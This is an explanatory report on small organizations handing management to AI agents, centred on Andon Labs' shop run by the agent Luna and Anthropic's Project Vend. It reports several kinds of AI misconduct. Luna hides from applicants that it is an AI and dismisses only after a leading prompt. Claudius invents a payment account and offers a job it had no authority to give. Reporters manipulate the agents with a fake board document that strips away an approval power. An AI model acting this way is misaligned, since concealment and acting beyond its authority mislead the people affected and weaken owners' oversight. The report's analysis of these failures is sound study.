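# Oversight and accountability when small organizations delegate management functions to AI agents

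## What small organizations hand to AI agents, and who answers for the result

In a café, a dental practice or a charity with six staff, one person usually does most of the managing. That person writes the rota, interviews applicants, answers complaints, orders stock and decides whom to dismiss. Software has helped with parts of this work for decades, but owners (the people who control the organization, alone or in a small group) have recently begun to hand larger parts of it to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It works out the steps needed to reach a goal set by the owner and carries them out using tools such as email, a payment card or a company's software.

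Algorithmic management is an older and wider idea. It means using software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers, whether or not the software uses AI. Ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms made it familiar. Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025), a dossier from the EU's agency for research on working conditions, separates systems that follow fixed rules from systems that learn patterns from data. A fixed rule might send a courier a job if the courier is within a mile of the client. Someone who can read the code can usually trace why a rule-based system made a decision, but even the developers of a learned model may struggle to explain a particular decision.

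The owner of a restaurant with twelve staff might buy a rota program and enter rules such as a five-day limit for each person, a first-aider on every shift and a ten o'clock finish for under-18s. The program fills in the grid, and if the grid looks odd, the owner can find the rule responsible. If the owner instead tells an AI agent to keep the restaurant staffed within a weekly wage budget, the agent might conclude that Saturdays need more people, rewrite the shift rules, pay for a job advertisement with the company card, interview the applicants by phone and send one of them an offer. Both systems do algorithmic management, but only the agent can make commitments to outsiders on the restaurant's behalf. An AI manager at a San Francisco shop has already hired staff and recommended a dismissal.

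### Four levels of delegation

How much an owner has delegated depends on what the agent may do before a person steps in. The table shows four levels of delegation for four kinds of work.

| | Hiring | Performance review | Customer relations | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drafts** | Writes an advertisement for the owner to edit | Turns the owner's notes into a written review | Writes a reply for the owner to send | Lists stock that is running low |
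| **Recommends** | Ranks applicants and suggests whom to interview | Suggests a rating or a warning | Suggests a refund and its amount | Suggests a supplier and a quantity |
| **Acts after approval** | Sends the offer once the owner agrees | Issues the warning once the owner agrees | Pays the refund once the owner agrees | Places the order once the owner agrees |
| **Acts alone** | Interviews, chooses and sends the offer | Monitors work and issues warnings | Settles complaints and pays refunds | Buys stock and changes computer systems |

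*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, uses a coarser scale of AI-assisted, AI-augmented and AI-automated management. Its middle step combines recommendations with actions that await a person's approval. These are worth separating for a busy owner, who still has to act on a recommendation, for example by phoning the applicant or writing the warning, and may reconsider while doing it. At an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person permits the next action, the work is already finished and the owner can release it with one tap, whereas refusing it may take up the afternoon.

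The level of delegation is set for each task, so the same agent may only draft staff reviews but buy coffee beans on its own authority. The label for a level does not always describe what the agent does. An agent that reads 200 applications and shows the owner the best five has recommended five people, but it has also rejected 195 on its own, and the owner will never see them. Eurofound describes platforms that work this way, showing the client only a pool of suitable candidates. This does save search time, but it does so because no person reviews those decisions.

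### How common this is

Published figures on algorithmic management look high mostly because they count ordinary software. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports that 90% of firms in the United States used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. Firms counted as adopters if they used any one of 15 tools, which ranged from software that allocates shifts or tracks working time to software that analyzes the tone of phone calls, so a digital time clock could be enough. Tools with heavier consequences were rarer. Across the six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance. The survey covered only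 firms with 20 or more employees, so these figures exclude the smallest employers.

Other surveys in Europe give quite different numbers. De Micheli and colleagues compare several from 2024. In one, researchers asked workers whether "a computer programme" monitored their performance, and classed 42.3% of EU workers as under algorithmic management. In another, researchers asked firms about "machines, systems or computers", and the figure was 14.5% of firms. The two shares need not match, because a firm can use a tool that affects only some of its staff. But the country rankings differ too. Denmark ranks highest in the first survey, at 70.1%, but falls below the EU average in a Eurobarometer poll of workers from the same year. De Micheli and colleagues conclude that no clear benchmark is possible. They do find that large companies use algorithmic management more often than small ones, and that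 most systems now in use assist managers instead of replacing their decisions.

Official business surveys measure whether a firm uses AI at all, even just to draft emails. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) breaks the results down by firm size, as do the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026).

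| Survey | What counted as using AI | Smallest businesses | Largest businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau, to May 2026 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Under 20% (4 or fewer employees) | 37% (250 or more) |
| ONS, June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 28% (0 to 9 employees) | 49% (250 or more) |
| Statistics Canada, April to May 2026 | AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months | 19.9% (1 to 4 employees) | 27.8% (100 or more) |

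Large firms lead in AI use everywhere, though very small ones are not as far behind as one might expect. In Canada, businesses with one to four employees use AI at a rate slightly above the 19.2% average for all businesses. Small firms that use AI may also use it more heavily. Among British businesses using AI, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees told the ONS that they used it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. Most use still involves little delegation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of American firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones.

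Far fewer businesses use AI agents than use AI at all. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed businesses with five or more staff in early 2025. According to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, 16% used AI and 7% of those users had agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses in the survey's scope. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade repeated the survey with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026 for its *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Overall AI use had doubled to 32%, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

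*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) has the best figure on agents in small and medium-sized firms. In this OECD survey, 3.6% of the firms using AI deployed agents, mainly for bookings, invoices and marketing campaigns. The respondents were customers of online platforms, about three-quarters of the AI users were in Japan, and Bianchini et al. warn against treating the sample as representative. The answers also date from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have improved a good deal since. Nobody has counted the small organizations that let an agent hire or supervise people, though there are probably still few of them.

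Statistics Canada's figures suggest movement in that direction. Among Canadian businesses using AI, the share with AI-based decision-making systems rose from 5.7% to 13.7% in a year. Owners may also have delegated more than they know. The ONS found that 55% of working people used AI for work or education, but only 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported using it. Some of that gap comes from how the two surveys framed their questions, and some may come from staff who brought in the tools themselves.

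### Control and accountability

An owner has control over a decision if the owner can foresee it, stop it and reverse it. Accountability means that someone must explain the decision to the people it affects and bear the consequences if it was wrong. In an ordinary small firm the same person has both, so there is little reason to distinguish them. Delegating to an agent separates them. Suppose an agent writes to an applicant overnight that the job needs someone without childcare commitments. The owner, who was asleep, had no control over the message but is accountable for what may be unlawful discrimination.

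A vendor, the company that supplies the AI system or the software built on it, can update the model overnight and change how every customer's agent behaves. Despite having this much control, the vendor may have a contract that leaves most of the loss with the customer.

Control also includes the separate abilities to reverse, explain and prevent a decision. An owner can reprint a bad rota but cannot unsend an email, and an applicant who has accepted an offer generally has a contract. A full decision record (the stored instructions, data, outputs and human actions needed to reconstruct a decision) helps an owner explain what happened but does not prevent it. An approval gate lets the owner stop a decision before it takes effect, but an owner who clicks through it without a record may be unable to say afterwards why an applicant was rejected.

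Managers already worry about accountability with much simpler software. In the OECD survey, their most common concern was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong (28%), followed by being unable to follow the software's logic (27%). Under the OECD's AI Principles, the organizations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate an AI system should all be accountable for its proper functioning, but the principles do not specify how to divide that responsibility among them. Governments adopted the principles as a recommendation, so an injured employee cannot base a lawsuit on them.

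### Why the claim lands on the organization

A court can impose duties only on legal persons, which are human beings and bodies that the law treats as persons, such as companies and many charities. A legal person can own property, make contracts, employ people and defend a lawsuit. At present, an AI agent can do none of these in its own right. It may spend from the company's account, but it has no money of its own to pay wages or damages, and an order against it would bind nobody. The word "agent" can mislead here, because lawyers use it for a person who acts on another's behalf, and the law does not recognize an AI agent as an agent of that kind. It is closer to a tool, so a court has to decide who used it.

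The formal employer is the person or company that the law treats as the worker's employer, regardless of who gives the daily instructions. If a café company lets an AI agent set shifts and issue warnings, the company is still the employer. It directly owes its workers their wages, a safe workplace and freedom from discrimination, and it keeps those duties even when it delegates the work to a manager, a consultant or a program.

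Organizations also become liable for what others do in their name. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. This rule fits software badly because software is not an employee, but a claimant may not need it. They could argue more simply that the organization itself acted, using a tool it chose. In contract law, a business can be bound by an offer sent through its own channels if the other side reasonably took the offer as genuine. An organization that connects an agent to its bank account without sensible checks may also be liable for its own carelessness. The details differ from country to country.

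Whose assets are at risk from the claim depends on the legal form of the business. A sole trader pays from personal savings, while a limited company usually risks only its own assets, though some laws also hold individuals liable if they took part in the wrong. Either business may try to recover the money from the vendor if the contract allows it.

Using an agent to manage freelancers can undermine an owner's claim to have no employees. Eurofound notes that matching workers with clients is compatible with self-employment, whereas giving instructions, assigning tasks, monitoring performance and setting standards suggest employment. Courts in France, Italy and Spain have relied on such algorithmic direction to rule that platform workers were employees. The highest courts to rule on the question in Sweden and Hungary reached the opposite conclusion about food couriers, stressing the workers'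 autonomy. These cases concern platforms, but the reasoning does not depend on the size of the business, so an owner who uses an agent to schedule, track and correct four "freelance" cleaners all day is creating evidence that they are employees.

### What is different in a small organization

In a large company, a line manager proposes a dismissal, the personnel department checks the file, and a lawyer reads the letter. In a small one, the owner writes the agent's instructions, reads its output and approves the result, so the person reviewing the work is the one least likely to notice if the instructions were bad.

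Small firms are also less likely to train staff or bring in outside help for AI. Among Canadian businesses using AI, Statistics Canada found that 68.1% of those with 100 or more employees had trained existing staff for it, compared with 24.0% of those with one to four. The larger firms were about three times as likely to bring in consultants or vendors (30.2% against 10.7%). In the OECD's survey of small and medium-sized firms, 32% met their need for digital skills by searching the internet, and 21% used generative AI. Only 13% regularly reviewed which staff had access to their information systems. Such reviews matter more once an AI agent has access to the company's email and payment card.

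In DSIT's survey, 67% of businesses using AI reported significant human input or checking of its outputs, and only 2% reported none. But 85% of the businesses using AI used it for language tasks such as generating text. Reading over a draft before sending it is much easier than reviewing what an agent did overnight, and the survey cannot show whether businesses that check drafts would check an agent's work too.

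Small organizations have less money to absorb mistakes or prevent them. A single unfair dismissal claim is a routine expense for a supermarket chain but may close a shop with five staff. A lawyer's review of a hiring process is also a heavier expense for a small employer, because it costs much the same for three hires as for three hundred. Some employment AI laws exempt employers below a certain headcount, but those employers still have their ordinary duties.

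Small organizations have one advantage in that the owner knows the staff. Eurofound points out that a system that allocates work by ratings or performance figures can discriminate because it ignores care responsibilities or disabilities, citing court decisions in Palermo and Bologna. The owner of a six-person café might know that the waiter who is late on Tuesdays takes his father to dialysis, but that fact is probably in no file the agent can read. If the agent only drafts or recommends, rather than acting alone, the owner has a chance to use that knowledge. Closeness can also distort the owner's judgment. An owner who has just quarreled with the waiter is a poor judge of a warning the agent proposes, and there may be nobody else to ask.

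## The San Francisco shop whose AI manager hired staff and recommended a dismissal

Andon Labs is a San Francisco start-up that studies how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that backed it, lists a team of eight in its company profile, *Andon Labs*. In the spring of 2026, the company opened a gift shop called Andon Market in the city's Cow Hollow district and made an AI agent named Luna the manager. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude language models, hired three people. In July it recommended that Andon Labs dismiss one of them for repeated lateness, and the company did.

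News of the dismissal came out on August 14, when TIME magazine published *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) and Andon Labs published its own account. The company said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. The details are more complicated than that claim suggests, and press reports contradict each other on some of them.

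### What Luna controlled

According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs leased the premises for three years and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company payment card and an internet connection. Luna had to open a shop there and run it at a profit. It could "do whatever it wanted" with the space, according to the launch announcement quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It watches the shop through stills from the security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. To buy a book, candle or print, customers pick up a corded telephone by the checkout tablet and talk to Luna.

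People kept the tasks that need a legal person. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, said in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that they had signed the lease. Their company, Andon Labs, also handled the permits and formally employed everyone who worked in the shop. Fortune (2026) reported that the staff had guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Andon Labs promised in its launch post that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but qualified the promise with "For now."

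Luna acted alone in everyday business. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna generated about its own work, listed a week's decisions that no human had approved first: orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to employees' schedules. When a checkout tool broke, Luna asked "the Board" for help. The post's answer to whether Luna could fire people was "technically yes", though Luna would try to work with them first. Luna also claimed ownership of the results, so that a failure of the shop would be its own failure, but this ownership is figurative at best because the $100,000 belonged to Andon Labs.

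The reports name three Claude models because Andon Labs changed the model while the shop was running. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the launch in April. By the time of the dismissal it was running on Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), which reprints a report from the business magazine Inc. The Next Web still gave Sonnet 4.6 in August, probably from the launch material. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* includes a photograph of the screen in the shop, which by December read Claude Fable 5.2. It is unclear when Sonnet was replaced by Opus, so the model that let an employee's lateness pass in the spring may not be the one that recommended dismissal in the summer.

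### Hiring by phone

Luna advertised the jobs on the job site Indeed. More than 100 people applied, and Luna interviewed about 20. It rejected some computer science students who were curious about the project but had never worked in retail, which seems sensible for a shop. It also offered some applicants a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Many human shopkeepers hire that fast, but they usually meet the applicant and can phone a former employer if they have doubts. Luna later proved poor at this kind of checking.

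Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. The Next Web quotes it as explaining that this is "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Luna admitted it only when candidates pressed it, for instance by asking it to turn on its camera. Luna treated suppliers the same way. However, it announced in its press release to the local media that an AI ran the shop, because that would attract interest.

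Luna did not tell applicants that an AI would judge them because some would refuse. This was a rational way to attract applicants, but it hid a fact they could reasonably object to. Luna set the company's disclosure policy while writing a job advertisement, without a human manager having to weigh the decision, although some employment laws now require employers to notify applicants.

According to the magazine SUCCESS, Luna paid its female employees $2 an hour less than the man it hired. With so few employees, the gap could have an innocent explanation, such as a difference in experience. But under California's Equal Pay Act, an employer that pays women less than a man for substantially similar work has to justify the difference. The employer here is Andon Labs, which would need to find the reason in Luna's records.

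### Shifts, cameras and broken mugs

SUCCESS reported that Luna reviewed security camera footage, saw an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour, and updated the staff handbook in response. An owner in the shop might have ignored this or mentioned it to the employee in passing, but Luna made a written rule for all staff.

The AI manager was much worse at tasks that required keeping track of things. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether anyone could come in. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, put 999 of them on sale, and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the storefront.

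Luna was also lenient with staff. TechFeed, in a Japanese summary of a report by the technology site The Decoder, gives Andon Labs' published figures for Luna and the agent that runs the company's café in Stockholm. Between them, the two agents approved all 26 requests for time off and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also approved a seven-day run of shifts that may have broken California labor law. The state generally requires premium pay for a seventh consecutive day of work in a workweek, and Andon Labs would owe that money even if no one there had checked the schedule.

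Giving authority to the agent also took it away from the shop's staff. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, visited in June and tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee behind the counter could not accept cash, a card or an online payment, because nobody had authorized the staff to take money. Torous and Noorily then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and Luna sent them payment links that failed and contradictory instructions. Their mugs arrived broken. A shop can usually keep selling when a human manager is away, because someone else knows how to use the till. Andon Labs could have avoided the payment problem by providing a card reader and stating in the handbook that staff could take payments.

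### The handbook that dropped out of memory

A language model can work on only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that runs for months keeps most of its history in stored files and searches them for whatever seems relevant to the current task. A rule that the search misses has no effect on what the agent does, even if the agent wrote it. Enforcing the phone rule took only one image and an immediate reaction, but enforcing punctuality requires keeping a count over weeks and comparing it with a policy.

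The sequence below combines several accounts of the dismissal. The most detailed are TechFeed's and 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of TIME's report.

1. Six days before hiring the employee, Luna wrote a handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of them, working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.
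3. There was other trouble. The employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, and the employee bought them anyway. On another day Luna wrote "STOP" when the employee was about to leave the shop with nobody in it.
4. A member of the Andon Labs staff told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit".
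5. Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning.
6. The staff member replied that the employee had already had several formal talks, including written warnings, and that these had not worked.
7. Luna went through the full history and recommended dismissal. It cited the lateness, the breach of spending rules, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
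8. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that a person should break the news in a conversation.

Sources disagree about the fifth step. TechFeed describes Luna's first proposal as only a verbal caution, while 凤凰网 and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describe a formal warning. Either way, Luna had found the rule and all the lateness it had recorded, but did not at first propose dismissal.

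The reports differ more seriously on who had warned the employee before. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* both say that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. But Andon Labs' own figures show that Luna gave no warnings for lateness, and Luna would hardly have needed someone to tell it about earlier warnings if it had been issuing them for months. 凤凰网 reports that the Andon Labs team had spoken to the employee offline several times, without result. Most likely, people at the company gave the warnings in person and Luna's files did not contain them.

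If so, the employee had two managers who did not share records. Luna set the shifts and excused the lateness, and according to colleagues it once told staff not to worry too much about being late. Meanwhile, people from the company were giving formal warnings about lateness. Reconstructing the case would require both the agent's logs and the recollections of whoever gave those warnings. The same problem will arise when an owner speaks privately to a waiter about their conduct and forgets to tell the agent that manages the rota.

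A much simpler system would have caught the lateness. The employee arrived on time for only six of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. A time clock with a fixed rule could have alerted someone that day, provided the late arrivals fell within 30 days and none had an excuse. Luna recorded only six late arrivals, but even that was twice the number in its own policy. An owner who wants a rule applied every time should probably put it into ordinary software and let the agent draft the letter.

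The bigger danger of an incomplete memory is unequal treatment. Suppose an agent records one employee's late arrivals but misses a colleague's, then finds that record in a search six weeks later. The first employee gets a warning and the second does not, though nobody decided to treat them differently. If the two differ in race, sex or age, the employer has to explain the pattern, and a gap in the agent's records is a weak explanation even when it is true.

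### Who made the decision

Andon Labs described the dismissal as Luna's decision, but "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". There is some support for this description, since Luna wrote the policy, assembled the grounds, and recommended dismissal without being told to, even though it had a milder option ready. According to The Next Web, Petersson said that the company would step in if a decision was illegal or unethical, and that it did not consider this decision either. By that account, the reviewers checked whether the dismissal was acceptable and left Luna to judge whether it was wise.

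However, a person at Andon Labs chose the moment and the subject. The question about "the right fit" was also leading, since managers seldom ask it about people they want to keep. The person then said that written warnings already existed, and Luna changed its answer once it accepted this. Under Luna's handbook, repeated lateness after a formal warning could lead to dismissal. Its first proposal therefore no longer made sense, and Luna needed little judgment to move to dismissal as the next step. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, felt that the people behind the project had led Luna to the decision, and the sequence of events supports that.

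Without the prompt, Luna would probably have kept excusing the lateness, as it had for months. Without Luna's recommendation, Andon Labs would probably have kept the employee on for a while longer, because the experiment depended on letting the agent manage. Both the prompt and the recommendation were necessary, but neither Luna nor Andon Labs did the whole job of a manager, who knows the history, weighs the alternatives and answers for the choice. Corbeels (2026), in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, sees a gap in accountability because an AI made the recommendation while people shaped it and carried it out. The commentator Goryachev points to the preceding months, when Luna had the policy, the shift records and the authority to act but did not.

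In terms of the levels of delegation, Luna recommended the dismissal and people acted on it. It is therefore wrong to say that the AI fired someone, and unfair to say that the humans fired someone and blamed the AI. Corbeels describes a gap in who thought the decision through, but legal responsibility was clear because Andon Labs was the formal employer throughout. Whether a review like this one would count as meaningful under data protection law is a separate question, which courts in Amsterdam have considered for Uber and Ola drivers.

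The Next Web overstates the human role when it writes that every decision of consequence followed a human prompt. Luna chose which applicants to interview and which to hire, and those decisions were consequential. The applicants it rejected had no one at Andon Labs to request a deep memory search on their behalf.

The company probably faced less legal scrutiny because it was in California, where employment is generally at will. An employer there can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not unlawful. Many other countries require a fair reason and a fair process. An employee in one of those countries might have argued that a manager who overlooks 11 late arrivals has waived the rule, or at least must give staff notice before enforcing it again.

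### Seven models and the same employee

To find out whether Luna's recommendation was peculiar to one model, Andon Labs replayed the scenario three times with each of seven AI models. Four models recommended dismissal every time. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, never did, and Andon Labs offered no explanation. Overall, Andon Labs found that more capable models recommended dismissal more consistently than weaker ones. A user of the social network X predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model known for flattering its users, would not fire anyone. Andon Labs tested that model too, and it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

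Three runs per model is very few. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time will do so in all three runs about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A model with GPT-4o's rate of 20% would recommend it in none of them about half the time, so the results cannot distinguish GPT-5.6 Terra from GPT-4o. They do show fairly clearly that Luna's answer was not unusual, since at least 12 of the 21 runs reached the same answer.

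These tests cannot show whether any of the models would have raised the lateness unprompted. In the scenario, a person had already raised it, but Luna's failure came earlier, in the months when nobody asked. Testing for that would take weeks of simulated shifts, with the handbook placed somewhere hard to find in the files. It would also help to ask the models the same leading question about a punctual employee. If they recommended dismissal there too, the question would be the main cause of their recommendations.

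The hiring replays are a reason to take that possibility seriously. To replace the dismissed worker, Luna favored a candidate who had missed the first interview and had changed jobs often. Andon Labs also replayed this decision.

| What the models knew | Result in 21 runs |
|---|---|
| The application, with its warning signs | 21 recommended hiring |
| The same, plus a reminder of how the last employee had behaved | 18 wanted to check references first |
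| No referee had answered, but the candidate had worked a paid trial shift | 17 recommended hiring |

The models interpreted the frequent job changes as broad experience. A reminder made most of them cautious, but the caution wore off even though the references they had requested never arrived. Luna likewise failed to reach any of the referees, but arranged the trial shift anyway and recommended the candidate again. The matter ended only when Andon Labs required at least one confirmed reference for hiring. Nobody could confirm one, so the candidate did not get the job.

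In both sets of replays, the models seem more agreeable than harsh. Most agreed when a person hinted that an employee might be the wrong fit, and all agreed when a person presented a candidate. One explanation is that the models lean toward whatever the sender of the latest message seems to want. Another is that the employee had a long record of misconduct and the candidate had little on file, so agreeing was the easy answer both times. The published numbers fit either explanation. Either way, the wording of a request can change the result, so an owner is safer asking the model to "review this person's attendance against the handbook" than asking "is this person right for us?"

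The reference rule worked, although the earlier reminder had not. A reminder is just more text in the model's input, and by the next message the model may give more weight to a successful trial shift. A condition that people enforce outside the agent does not depend on the agent's judgment or memory.

### The employer in the background

Petersson defends the dismissal mainly by saying that a human boss would have acted much sooner. This seems right about the timing, since few shopkeepers would put up with an employee who is late for three shifts in four and sometimes leaves the shop shut for hours. But a human boss would probably also have spoken to the employee after the third or fourth time, when there was still a good chance of fixing the problem. The AI manager stayed silent for months and then recommended dismissal, which was slower than normal management and arguably no kinder.

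Andon Labs also let the delay continue. Petersson told reporters that the company had designed its oversight to let the system show what it could do, without steering it in real time. That is reasonable in an experiment, but it is a poor way to run a shop, because the people watching could see the problem and had a scientific reason not to intervene.

The delay cost the shop money. Its account fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. Some of that must have gone on ordinary opening expenses such as stock and fittings, so the drop overstates how badly Luna traded. Petersson blamed the losses partly on lenient management and partly on weak business sense, and The Next Web reported that Andon Labs had never expected a profit. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes the case as an incident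 because of the financial harm to the shop. That is an odd reason to choose when someone lost a job. An AI system wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official view.

The staff disagreed about working for Luna. Ynetnews reports that workers found having an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), a part-time employee who had been there from the start called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him, and he described his former colleague as unreliable and strange to work with, but it bothered him that Luna could not make the shop profitable. The shop had three employees, so these views may come from different people, and his finding the job easy does not show that Luna managed well. The case against the dismissed employee, who remains anonymous,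 comes from the employer and this one colleague.

Barmann considers the shop a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it, and admits that covering it helps the company. The criticism has some force, because a headline about an AI boss firing a human is good publicity for Andon Labs. On its Y Combinator profile, the company advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls safety from human oversight "a mirage". But much of what it published is unflattering to its own product, including the forgotten handbook, the nudge and figures for the failed hiring replays. A company interested only in advertising could have told a simpler story. Andon Labs says it runs the shop because businesses like it are coming anyway and somebody should study them first. The main weakness of the evidence is that Andon Labs designed the test, employed the staff, intervened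 in the events and then wrote them up.

Andon Labs' role as a standby employer limits how far the shop's experience applies to other businesses. The company had engineers who could read Luna's logs, money it was prepared to lose, and people with time to watch a manager at work. An owner who delegates hopes to save that time. In a café with one owner and an agent, the lateness might have continued until a customer complained, and the agent might have hired the replacement without references. One shop can't establish how often such things happen, but it shows that an agent with a clear policy, adequate records and full authority can still fail to apply the policy for months.

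A formal employer always stands behind an AI manager, so the harder case for liability is one where that employer is not paying attention, rather than one where nobody stands behind the agent, as The Next Web suggests. Even though Andon Labs was paying attention, its staff worked under a manager that lost track of the schedule and forgot the rules.

Petersson worries about later models. He told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live with bosses like that. The replays give his worry a little support, since the more capable models dismissed staff more readily, though they would also have hired almost anyone. Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer than any model in the August replays.

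## Purchasing, contracts and data: an office shop, a Stockholm café and a deleted database

Luna stopped backing an unchecked candidate only after Andon Labs made a confirmed reference a hiring condition that the agent could not waive. Enforceable limits are just as important when an agent buys stock, agrees contracts or runs computer systems. Mistakes in that work tend to surface quickly, as a strange delivery or a missing file. Some of the earliest well-documented mistakes happened at an office shop in San Francisco that sold goods from a fridge.

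### The office fridge

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment, and the first phase lasted about a month, according to The Decoder. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web and keep notes, but its email tool sent no real emails. Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius did not know the wholesaler was Andon Labs.

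The shop lost money. Anthropic traces the steepest fall to a large purchase of metal cubes, which one employee had asked for as a joke and others then wanted too. Claudius quoted prices without checking the cost and sold the cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

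Its instructions did limit buying. In *Project Vend*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the part of the prompt that gave the storage space as about 30 of each product and added, "Do not make orders excessively larger than this." That wording leaves the model to decide what is excessive, whereas an order form that rejected any quantity above 40 would have enforced a fixed limit.

### What helped in the second phase

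Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on phase two, describes much better business results. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Claudius gained a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic had moved it to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added a customer database, a web browser, a tool for collecting payment before ordering, and stock records that always showed what each item had cost.

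Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before quoting for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. It is impossible to tell how much of the recovery came from this procedure, because Anthropic kept changing several things at once and customers had begun to tire of haggling. Still, the procedure is well suited to preventing the earlier failures, since an agent is unlikely to sell below cost by accident if it has to look up the cost first.

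The supervisor was less successful. Anthropic made a second agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive, with sales targets to enforce and the power to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, so some of the generosity continued in another form. It approved about eight in nine requests for lenient treatment of customers. On some nights the two agents drifted into exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that they ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. Seymour was a poor substitute for a human supervisor, which matters to owners considering a second agent because they have no time to supervise the first.

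Some errors continued after all the improvements. An engineer proposed that the shop fix a price in advance for onions in January, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the wage was well below California's minimum. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for one option. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control.

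None of this cost much, partly because Anthropic had never given Claudius access to a payment interface, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. The limit on giving stock away was easier to get around. When reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over a machine, they manipulated the agent into handing out its entire inventory for free, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). They also produced a fake board document suspending Seymour's power of approval, and Seymour accepted it. That power seems to have existed only as text in the agents' conversation, so the reporters could remove it by adding a document.

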